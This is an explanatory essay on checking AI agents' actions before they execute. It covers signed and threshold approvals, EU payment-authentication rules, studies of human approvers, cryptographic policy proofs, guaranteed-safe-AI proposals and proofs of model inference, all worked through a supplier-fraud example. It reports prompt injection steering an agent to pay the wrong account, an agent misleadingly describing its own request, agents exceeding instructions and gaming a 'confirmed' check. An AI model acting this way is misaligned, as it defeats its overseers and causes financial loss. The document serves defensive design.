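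A further test of 85 cases resembles the supplier fraud more closely. An injected instruction asked the agent to call the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as paying 500 dollars to a stranger instead of an 85 dollar bill. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker in every case without the defence and in none with it. The result with the defence is less informative than it looks, because staff had signed the correct arguments beforehand and the system only had to compare two values.

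In the invoice case, nobody yet knows which account number is correct. If the signed template contains the supplier's old account number, the gate will reject the new one even if the supplier really has changed banks. If the template accepts any account in the supplier file, it will accept the fraudster's. The employee has to determine the correct account before signing, because the cryptography will preserve that decision even if it is wrong.

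The design also reduces flexibility somewhat. On 30 office tasks from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany, the share the agent fully completed fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent, a difference of one task. A looser measure of usefulness fell from 49.0 to 40.5 percent. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely, such as research and coding assistants, because nobody can sign their steps in advance. They also leave the direct link between signing keys and staff roles to future work, so another mechanism must establish that the signer had the right to approve 48,000 euros. They assume that staff keep control of the signing keys.

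### Several approvers and one stolen key

A company that doubts this last assumption can require more than one approver. In an *m*-of-*n* scheme, any *m* people from a group of *n* can together approve an action. Suppose payments above 10,000 euros need approval from any two of the finance director, the controller and the head of purchasing. In the simplest version, the gate collects signatures over the same action digest until it has valid ones from two of the three.

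The bank may accept only one signature from the company, made with one key. Threshold signatures solve this by dividing the key into shares. The idea goes back to Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). For a two-of-three scheme, the company hides the key *s* in a random line:

f(x) = s + ax (mod q)

where *a* is a random number, *q* is a large prime and "mod q" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. The approvers receive f(1), f(2) and f(3) respectively. Two points determine a line, so any two approvers could recover f(0), which is *s*. A single point reveals nothing, because for every possible value of *s* there is a line that passes through it. Requiring *m* approvers takes a polynomial of degree *m* − 1 instead of a line.

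Recovering *s* on one computer would give thieves a new target. In a threshold signature scheme, each approver's device instead uses its share to compute part of a signature, and a program combines the parts. The combined signature can be checked against the company's public key in the ordinary way, and no machine ever holds *s* during signing. However, the bank usually cannot tell from the signature who signed, so the gate has to log the approvers' names separately.

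Suppose a thief steals the controller's key. If her approval alone were enough, he could pay himself. Under the two-of-three rule, he can sign a fraudulent payment, but the gate won't release the money until a second person approves. The finance director and the head of purchasing can still approve real invoices together, so the company can keep paying them while it deals with the theft.

With separate signatures, the company repairs the damage by removing the controller's public key from the gate's list and registering a new one. With a threshold scheme, the approvers can create new shares of the same key on a new random line, so the public key at the bank can stay the same. They must destroy the old shares, because the thief could combine the stolen share with a forgotten copy of another approver's old share to recover the whole key.

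If each key has an independent probability *p* of being stolen in a year, the probability that thieves get at least two of the three is 3p² − 2p³. For *p* = 1 percent, that is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single approver. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because if the same department manages all three phones, one break-in may expose all three keys.

Until the company notices the theft, the thief may not need a second key, because it is enough for one of the other two approvers to tap "approve" on a request that already carries the controller's genuine-looking signature.

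### Tying the approval to what the approver saw

European payment law has for years required some payment approvals to be bound to the details of the payment. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), part of the technical standards under the payment services directive PSD2, covers remote electronic payments that need strong authentication of the payer. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The bank may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

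Suppose the director sees a request to pay 48,000 euros to the supplier's old account number and approves it. The agent then reads the letter about new bank details and replaces the account number in the payment. The action digest no longer matches the one she signed, so the gate refuses the payment. Before the agent can pay the new account, the gate has to send her another request showing the new number.

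The protection depends on how the system identifies the payee. The European Banking Authority has explained that the regulation does not specify how to do this. A system can use the account number, or IBAN, and the code may include only part of it or none, provided that the system meets the requirements of Article 5 in some other way. If a system identified the payee only by the supplier's name, the approval could remain valid after the account changed. The company's own digest should therefore include the full account number.

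For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Read literally, this would let someone swap the amounts of a 48,000 euro payment to one supplier and a 2,000 euro payment to another, since neither the total nor the list of payees changes. A digest that covers every line would detect the swap.

The company also cannot rely on the bank to consult its director. The European Commission allows an exception to strong authentication for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, although adding to or changing that list requires it. Another exception covers dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities consider at least equally secure. A purchasing agent connected to the bank through such a system may never trigger the Article 5 check.

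A more basic limit is that binding protects the director only from changes made after she decides. In the running example, the bank details changed last week, before anyone asked for approval. The director sees the new account number, approves it, and receives a code that matches it, even if a fraudster put that number in the supplier file.

Comparing names might help. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. The bank checks whether the name matches the account identifier, so an account in a stranger's name should produce a warning. A regulation replacing part of PSD2 would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably around the middle of 2029. The European Parliament plans to vote on the regulation on 14 December 2026. A fraudster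 might still get through by opening an account under a company name similar to the supplier's.

Binding also depends on the screen showing the action that the director signed. The European Banking Authority allows the bank to generate the code at any stage before final authorization, and not necessarily on the payer's device, if the displayed information stays protected throughout. An AI agent adds a new risk because it can write a fluent description of its own request. It could describe the fraudulent payment as a "monthly payment to a regular supplier", which would be true but would omit the one fact that matters.

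Gervais therefore recommends that the approval screen take its critical details from the same structured description the system will execute. The gate should generate the screen from the fixed-form action that it hashes, and keep the agent's explanation visibly separate. It should also store a hash of the displayed text with the approval, so that an investigator can later establish what the screen showed the director. Malware on her phone could still show one account number and sign another. A separate signing device with its own small screen reduces that risk.

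### What people approve

If all this works, the gate has reliable evidence that the director consented to the payment on her screen, but not that she was right to consent. The best evidence on how well people make such decisions comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission many times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A careful reviewer would also accept 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless, so these rates don't show that people approve carelessly. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with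 the checks off.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This is a very poor result, but there are reasons to treat it with caution. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and someone guarding a company's bank account might pay more attention. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may also differ from those who don't. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated alternative, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

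*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually, some relied on a model to review actions, and some set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

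The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than individual approval did (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so it's unclear from the experiment why people with rules approved more.

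*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, found that software practitioners monitored an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. After a purchasing agent has handled 500 invoices correctly, for example, a reviewer may trust it enough to check the next one less closely, even if that invoice is fraudulent.

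Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias, and they documented it long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

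Doctors often override hospital software's warnings about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of them, and that roughly half of those overrides were appropriate. This may explain how the habit forms, since a doctor who is often right to dismiss an alert has little reason to read the next one closely.

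Doctors dismissing warnings and programmers accepting requests both tend to choose whatever lets the work continue, although the comparison is not exact because one group is dismissing and the other is accepting.

### Would fewer and better requests help?

A defender of human approval can reply that these results are evidence against poorly designed approval requests, not against approval itself. On this view, a company should allow routine actions under a written rule, ask people about only the few that matter, and give them the information they need to decide.

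There is decent evidence that doctors comply with a larger share of alerts when software grades them by severity and interrupts less for minor ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same medical knowledge, only one of which graded its alerts this way. Doctors at that hospital complied with 29 percent of alerts, against 10 percent at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 and 34 percent. The software at the first hospital did not let doctors simply click past the most severe alerts, so the 100 percent is better evidence for gates that block an action than for improved judgement.

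Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how millions of users responded to browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates and a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, so people evidently do not ignore all warnings. The two browsers had different users, so design may explain only part of the gap between their certificate warnings.

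*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the most direct test with AI agents, a user study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them harmful. In a typical harmful request, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that it had filled, several steps earlier, with data the user wanted kept private. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

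| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

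Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, reduced approvals of harmful requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the rearranged screen may not have helped. It made no difference for harmful requests that involved a dependency across several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Half of all requests in the study were harmful, far more than a finance director would see, and this probably kept the volunteers alert.

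Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans its coding agent submitted for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This supports making better requests, since a plan gives people something to disagree with. But many of those users may have wanted a different solution, so the figure is evidence that they paid attention more than that they caught dangerous actions.

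The reply is therefore partly right. Better screens help, and the effect is large when the old screen left out essential facts. Reducing the number of requests is less clearly useful by itself, as Yan's experiment shows. About a quarter of the harmful requests got through even with the best screen in the table.

For the 48,000 euro payment, a good screen would show that the account number changed six days ago and that nobody has confirmed it by telephone. The director still could not tell from the screen whether the new account is genuine. She needs outside information to know that, such as from the telephone call in the company's rule. Making approval depend on that call is a much stronger safeguard than relying on her to read the screen carefully.

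Some developers instead replace the human approver with a model. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The check missed 17 percent of the cases in another Anthropic evaluation, which used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said earlier amounted to consent. Anthropic does not offer the check as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A model's "yes" also does not count as approval, because only a person can give that.

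### Requiring two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies the two-person idea to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the duties for this class of system to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

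A two-person rule helps most at a company that already reviews well. If two people judged independently and each approved 24.2 percent of harmful requests, as with the best screen in the table, both would approve about 6 percent. If each approved 86.4 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, both would approve about 75 percent. The protection also weakens quickly if a key is stolen. In the two-of-three scheme, a thief with one key needs approval from only one of the two remaining approvers, and at 24.2 percent each he would get it about 43 percent of the time.

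Real reviewers are rarely independent. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the computer did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. These crews worked side by side. The AI Act requires separate verification, which may work better, but two people who read the same misleading screen in separate rooms can still make the same mistake. For the supplier's invoice, it would be safer for one approver to compare the invoice with the order and the other to telephone the supplier.

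## Proving that an action satisfies a written rule

When the company's gate checks the 48,000 euro payment against the policy, the bank learns only the result. The bank could repeat the check if it had the supplier file, but the company may not want to share a list of everyone it buys from. Instead, the agent, or a program working for it, can attach a proof to the payment instruction showing that the payment satisfies a stated condition. The bank checks this proof before it releases the money.

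### Code and requests that carry proofs

The idea comes from the problem of running software written by strangers. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the programmer most of the work of showing that a program is safe. The recipient publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each. For example, a program may read a memory address only if the address holds valid data. The programmer then attaches a formal proof that the program follows this policy.

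The program's author and its recipient use the same method to turn the program into a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The author has to find the proof, which can be slow and may need human help. The recipient only recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If someone alters the program on the way, the old proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The recipient needs no cryptography and has to trust only the short checking program and the policy, not the author.

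One of Necula's examples was a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy required the routine to read only valid memory and return an integer. It did not require the sum to be correct, so a routine that always returned zero could also have carried a valid proof.

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the approach to access requests. Suppose the finance director has signed the statement "the head of purchasing decides which accounts we may pay", and the head of purchasing has signed "we may pay this account". The agent can combine the two into a short proof that the payment is permissible, and the gate checks the signatures and each step of the proof. The requester has to supply the proof because their logic is so expressive that no general procedure can decide whether a request follows from the policy, but checking a finished proof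 is still simple. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built a working system on this idea, by then called proof-carrying authorization.

The bank would see every statement the agent relied on, because these proofs are not designed to hide anything from the checker. Newer designs use cryptographic proofs, which can be much shorter than the data behind them and can keep that data secret.

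### From a rule to a number that must be zero

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent's action arrive with a certificate:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

Here policyID identifies the rule φ and the version of the compiler that translated it, and pub is the public data needed to check the action. The entries vk and paramsHash identify the approved verification key and settings, and π is the proof. It proves the statement

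∃w. R(pub, w) = 0

where *w* is private data, called the witness, and R is an arithmetic expression compiled from the rule and the action. In words, there is some private data that makes the expression zero.

The compiler represents "true" as zero and "false" as a positive number. Each logical connective then has a counterpart in arithmetic:

- "s equals t" becomes (s − t)², which is zero only if they are equal.
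- "φ and ψ" becomes φ + ψ, since two numbers that are never negative add up to zero only if both are zero.
- "φ or ψ" becomes φ × ψ, which is zero if either factor is.
- "For every entry in a table" becomes a sum over the entries.

Suppose the company's rule allows payments of up to 50,000 euros to accounts on its verified list. For simplicity, let the list contain accounts 17, 42 and 88, and let the payment go to account 42. Being on the list means being equal to 17 or 42 or 88, so the expression is

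(42 − 17)² × (42 − 42)² × (42 − 88)² = 625 × 0 × 2,116 = 0

For account 43 it would be 676 × 1 × 2,025 = 1,368,900, and the check would fail.

Checking the amount requires a comparison. Gabbay assigns it 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't, but a working system has to build the comparison from arithmetic too. A common method is to write the difference, 50,000 − 48,000 = 2,000, as 16 binary digits and require each digit *b* to satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which forces it to be 0 or 1. An amount of 60,000 would give −10,000, which no 16 binary digits can represent.

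Gabbay also shows how to certify a calculation with repeated steps. To certify that 2² = 4, the witness must be a table that also contains 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with a pointer from each line to the one it depends on. A table with only the correct answer fails because it omits the derivation. A company could use the same structure to certify a running total of the day's payments, which would catch an agent that splits one large payment into five.

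The last step turns the arithmetic into a short proof. Many proof systems combine all the constraints into a single equation between two polynomials. If the witness violates even one constraint, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at no more than *d* points if their degree is *d*. Comparing them at one random point from an enormous range is therefore enough. Groth16, a widely used system, fixes this point in advance during a setup ceremony. The participants must destroy it afterwards, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs.

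These systems mostly use modular arithmetic, where only remainders count, so Gabbay's rule for "and" needs care. For instance, 1² + 2² = 0 modulo 5, although neither term is zero. Gabbay suggests proof systems designed for whole numbers as one possible basis, and expects a practical compiler to use different encodings from the simple ones above.

### A proof tied to one agent and one request

A valid certificate could still be misused if someone attached it to a different payment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a relation, R_CVA, that specifies what the proof has to be tied to. The checker sees a public statement *x*, and the prover also knows a witness *w*:

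x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

R_CVA(x, w) = 1 exactly when four conditions hold:

1. CommitID(sk, ρ) = id. The prover knows the secret key *sk* and random number ρ behind the agent's public identifier.
2. H_q(Encode(q)) = h_q. The private request *q*, written in a fixed form, has the public digest h_q.
3. H_c(Encode(c)) = h_c. The same holds for the context *c*, the circumstances on which the rule depends.
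4. P(attrs, q, c) = 1. The request satisfies policy P, identified by pid, given the context and the agent's private attributes.

The first condition prevents another agent from using the proof. The second prevents the purchasing agent from obtaining a proof for the supplier's old account and then paying the new one. The third prevents it from using a proof made before the bank details changed. The gate also has to check that the time *t* is recent and that nobody has used the number *n* before. Both are part of *x*, so a thief cannot attach a new number to an old proof.

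The prototype covers only part of this relation. It has a single fixed policy and no commitment to the context. The missing commitment is a serious gap for the company's rule about changed accounts, because that rule depends on the date of the change and the telephone confirmation, which are both part of the context. The security arguments are informal sketches, and no independent cryptographer has audited the circuit (the set of arithmetic constraints that encodes the rule).

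The circuit may also be too small to hash the agent's plan. It has 531 constraints, whereas standard circuits for SHA-256, the hash function the prototype uses, need tens of thousands. If the prototype computes the hash outside the circuit, the proof is tied to a particular digest but doesn't show that the plan behind the digest is the one that satisfied the rule.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández ran the prototype 20 times on a desktop computer.

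| Step | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the witness | 61.9 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Generating the proof | 351.9 ms | 26.6 ms |
| Checking the proof | 309.4 ms | 22.6 ms |

The proof is 805 bytes. The three steps take about 0.7 seconds when run one after another, a negligible delay for an invoice. Each step's time includes starting Node.js, which probably accounts for much of the checking time. The results are also a poor guide to larger rules, because with Groth16 the proving time increases as a rule grows, though the checking time stays roughly constant. Gabbay reports no timings, so the only measurements here are from one very small circuit.

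Changing the rule also takes work. If the company shortens its waiting period for new accounts from thirty days to twenty, and the period is fixed in the circuit, someone has to compile a new circuit. Groth16 also requires a new setup and new keys.

### When an ordinary check would do

Suppose the bank receives the payment with a proof that the amount is within the limit and the account is on the company's verified list. The bank holds only a commitment to the list, the root of a Merkle tree. The bank learns from the proof that this account is in the tree, but it learns nothing about the other suppliers.

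The proof doesn't need to cover the amount if the bank knows the limit, because the bank can see the amount in the payment instruction and compare the two numbers. The bank also needs to know where the root came from. If the agent supplied it, the agent could commit to a list containing only the fraudster's account. The finance director should therefore sign each new root, and the bank should reject old ones so that it doesn't keep accepting payments to suppliers the company has removed.

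The list can stay secret here even without a zero-knowledge proof. The employee who confirms an account could sign a dated statement containing the account number, and the agent could attach this statement to the payment. The bank would see only that account. This is much simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, and the bank has to trust the same employee either way.

The case for a proof is stronger when the rule depends on numbers that must stay secret. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* gives the example of a fund whose trading agent must respect position limits and avoid certain companies. An investor wants evidence that the agent always complied, but the fund can't reveal its positions because the investor also backs its competitors. A signed report would hide the positions, but the investor would have to trust the fund. An audit months later would be expensive and reconstruct only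 a fraction of what happened.

A proof is worth producing mainly when the party at the gate isn't allowed to see the data and doesn't trust whoever evaluated the rule. If the bank is allowed to see the data, it can apply the rule itself. If it trusts the company's gate, the gate's signature is enough. But even when nothing is secret, a proof helps if the rule is hard to evaluate and the proof is easy to check, as in Appel and Felten's logic.

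o1Labs adds a further condition, that the agent delegates work to other agents, possibly in other organizations. Their separate proofs can then be combined into one. This seems too strict as a general requirement, since the fund's investor would benefit from a proof even if a single agent did all the trading. But o1Labs is developing this technology, so its view that most workflows don't need such proofs deserves some weight.

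### True proofs about false inputs

Premise 4 of the argument for gates requires the rule to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions. If the fraudster's account is already on the verified list, a proof that the payment satisfies the rule is correct but does not prevent the company from losing 48,000 euros.

Keeping the list secret can make this worse, because the bank sees only a valid proof. An accountant at the bank who saw the whole list might notice that the company had added this account six days earlier, or that it belonged to a person with no connection to the supplier. Requiring a signed record of the telephone call for each entry would make the fraud harder, but the proof would still depend on whoever made the call.

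The rule can also fail when every input is true. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that an action can satisfy the encoded policy without satisfying the policy the organization intended. The company wants to pay what it owes. The rule "the amount is within the limit and the account is verified" only approximates that, since it also allows payment for goods that never arrived. Requiring a delivery note would help, but someone could still submit one for an empty box.

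Gabbay also accepts that a certificate doesn't prove that the policy was wisely chosen or that the compiler translated it without errors. Either problem is harder to notice in a formula than in plain English, because fewer people in the finance department can read a formula. Someone should test the compiled rule on payments it ought to refuse, including the one to the fraudster.

### Guaranteed safe AI

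Some researchers hope to use proofs for much more than payments. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. A program of only a few hundred lines can check a proof, even one that took great ability to find. A gate could therefore accept a proof from an AI that nobody trusts or understands. They propose building these gates into secure hardware that controls dangerous equipment, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

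Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. If a safety property of a finite system has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. However, the first step of this argument concerns a mathematical description of the system, and a proof about that description applies to a real synthesiser only if the description is accurate, including its assumptions about physical attacks and faulty sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro list both as unsolved problems. For sensors, they suggest comparing several sources, much as the company compares a letter with a telephone call.

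*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI cannot act directly, because the verifier has to approve its outputs.

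This kind of gate is more ambitious than any discussed so far, because Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens after the tool call, whereas the company's gate applies a rule to the call itself. For the invoice, the specification might require that the money reach the supplier, and the world model would have to predict who controls the account.

One objection is that the specification and the world model are the hard parts, and the proof inherits any mistake in them. Before either proposal appeared, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic advanced AI would keep to a goal such as treating humans safely. He noted that even a design proved safe under current physics might lose its guarantee when physicists revised their theories.

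Physics seems to me the lesser problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain that "harm" is hard to specify because whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute may work in normal conditions but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. An agent under pressure to clear invoices, for instance, might learn which entries make a file count as "confirmed".

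They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a weaker model gives a weaker guarantee, and that the model need not predict human behaviour exactly if the verifier checks every behaviour the model allows. They also argue that any other approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world too, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would be evidence that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

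The point about open assumptions is good and also applies to modest gates, since an auditor can question a written rule about changed accounts more easily than a model's unexplained judgement. The last reply is weaker, because an AI may need to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything it might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to cover human behaviour.

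Allowing for uncertainty can also greatly weaken the guarantee. In a simple example, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 0.1 percent per step, this bound is about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

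Both groups also argue for starting with properties that are easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. They say that proving such properties would be valuable long before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans". This argument is the most convincing part of the programme, but it supports narrow gates much more than a general guarantee of safety.

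The 2026 work on certificates fits this narrower aim. Gabbay shows how to translate a precise rule into something a proof system can check, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández have a partial prototype. Neither attempts to define harm or model the world outside the gate. When Shivakumar and colleagues used Agenra, sending one public report to Alice took several versions of the policy, which suggests that even narrow rules are hard to get right. A better proof system would not have shortened that work, and the company could not use one to find out who owns the supplier's new account.

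## Proving which model produced an output

A proof that a payment satisfies the company's rule is valid whichever model proposed the payment, and that proof is often enough. A gate needs separate evidence of which model produced the output when the model runs on someone else's machines, or when permission covers only one evaluated model.

Suppose the company rents its purchasing agent's model from a provider. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model, and the request to pay 48,000 euros would probably look the same. Or suppose the company tested one model on several hundred old invoices, some of them forged, and its policy allows only that model to propose payments above 10,000 euros. A newer version may be better at spotting forgeries, but the company hasn't tested it, so the gate should refuse its proposals above that amount.

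*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether the model now running is the one that third parties evaluated. Developers would also benefit, because it would expose an insider who tampered with a deployed model.

A company that runs the model on its own computers has less use for such a proof, since it can hash the weights file whenever it loads the model.

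### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a complete system for producing proofs of inference from models whose weights anyone can download.

The process starts with a commitment to the weights, built from Merkle trees. The company must not accept this commitment from the server that answers its requests, because the server could commit to the cheap model and then truthfully prove that it ran that model. In Solberg's design, a public registry publishes the commitment when the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment, so the company doesn't have to trust the registry much.

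The next problem is that an honest server can get slightly different numbers from the same model and prompt. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 4 + 4 first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor may add in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. Occasionally this changes which token (a word or part of a word) scores highest, and all the text after it may then change too.

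A proof requires a computation with only one correct output, so Sable replaces the model with an integer surrogate, a function that approximates the original using only whole numbers. Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, scaled by a power of two. The longest sums in a layer's matrix products have 2¹⁵ terms, each at most 127² in magnitude, so the total stays below 2²⁹ and the computer can hold it exactly. Every rounding step follows a fixed rule, including how to break ties.

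Many services also choose each token partly at random, and a dishonest server could keep drawing random numbers until it got an answer it liked. In Sable, the company sends a fresh random number with its request. The server hashes this number together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings, and the hash determines all later random choices.

### Turning a layer into equations

A model of this kind has many layers, 64 in Solberg's main example. Each layer multiplies tables of numbers by tables of weights, rounds the results and applies a few functions such as exponentials. The proof has to cover every step, which means writing each one as equations that hold only if the server did it correctly. Cryptographers call this translation arithmetization, and Gabbay's compiler does the same for written rules.

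Rounding is a simple example. Suppose a sum comes to 100 and the next step needs it divided by 16 and rounded, which gives 6. The server commits to the 6 and proves that

0 ≤ 100 + 8 − 16 × 6 < 16

The middle part is 12, so the condition holds. An incorrect answer would fail, since 7 would give −4 and 5 would give 28.

Sable's equations use modular arithmetic with the prime *p* = 2,130,706,433, because numbers of that size fit into one machine word, which makes the proof faster. But as with Gabbay's rule for "and", the two sides of an equation can then have the same remainder without being equal, and a server could use this to change the computation and still pass. Solberg therefore adds bounds to every equation and proves that neither side can grow large enough to wrap around. The bounds are tedious to work out, and leaving out even one can let a forgery through.

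For a run of 4,096 tokens, the server commits to about 83 billion numbers, not counting the weights, so checking them one at a time is impractical.

### A sumcheck by hand

Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a server convince a checker that a long sum is correct without the checker adding it up.

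In a four-term example, the server multiplies the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 2) entry by entry and adds the results. Two bits, *x* and *y*, identify each position.

| x | y | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The total is 21. Both lists can be written as formulas that give the right entry at each position:

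a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

b(x, y) = 2 + x − y

These formulas also have values where *x* and *y* are neither 0 nor 1, and the protocol depends on that.

1. The server claims that the total is 21. It leaves *x* open, adds up the products for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the resulting polynomial, f(x) = (1 + 2x)(2 + x) + (2 + 2x)(1 + x) = 4 + 9x + 4x². The checker confirms that f(0) + f(1) = 4 + 17 = 21.
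2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 3, and computes f(3) = 67. The server now has to justify 67.
3. The server sends g(y) = a(3, y) × b(3, y) = (7 + y)(5 − y) = 35 − 2y − y². The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 35 + 32 = 67.
4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 2, and computes g(2) = 27. It then works out a(3, 2) = 9 and b(3, 2) = 3 from the formulas. Their product is 27, so it accepts.

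Suppose the server falsely claims 22. The true f fails the check in step 1, so the server sends another polynomial, such as 4 + 10x + 4x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. At x = 3 this gives 70 instead of 67, so the server needs g(0) + g(1) = 70 to pass the check in step 3. It can send g(y) = 35 + y − y², since 35 + 35 = 70. But g(2) = 33, while 9 × 3 is still 27, so the checker rejects the claim.

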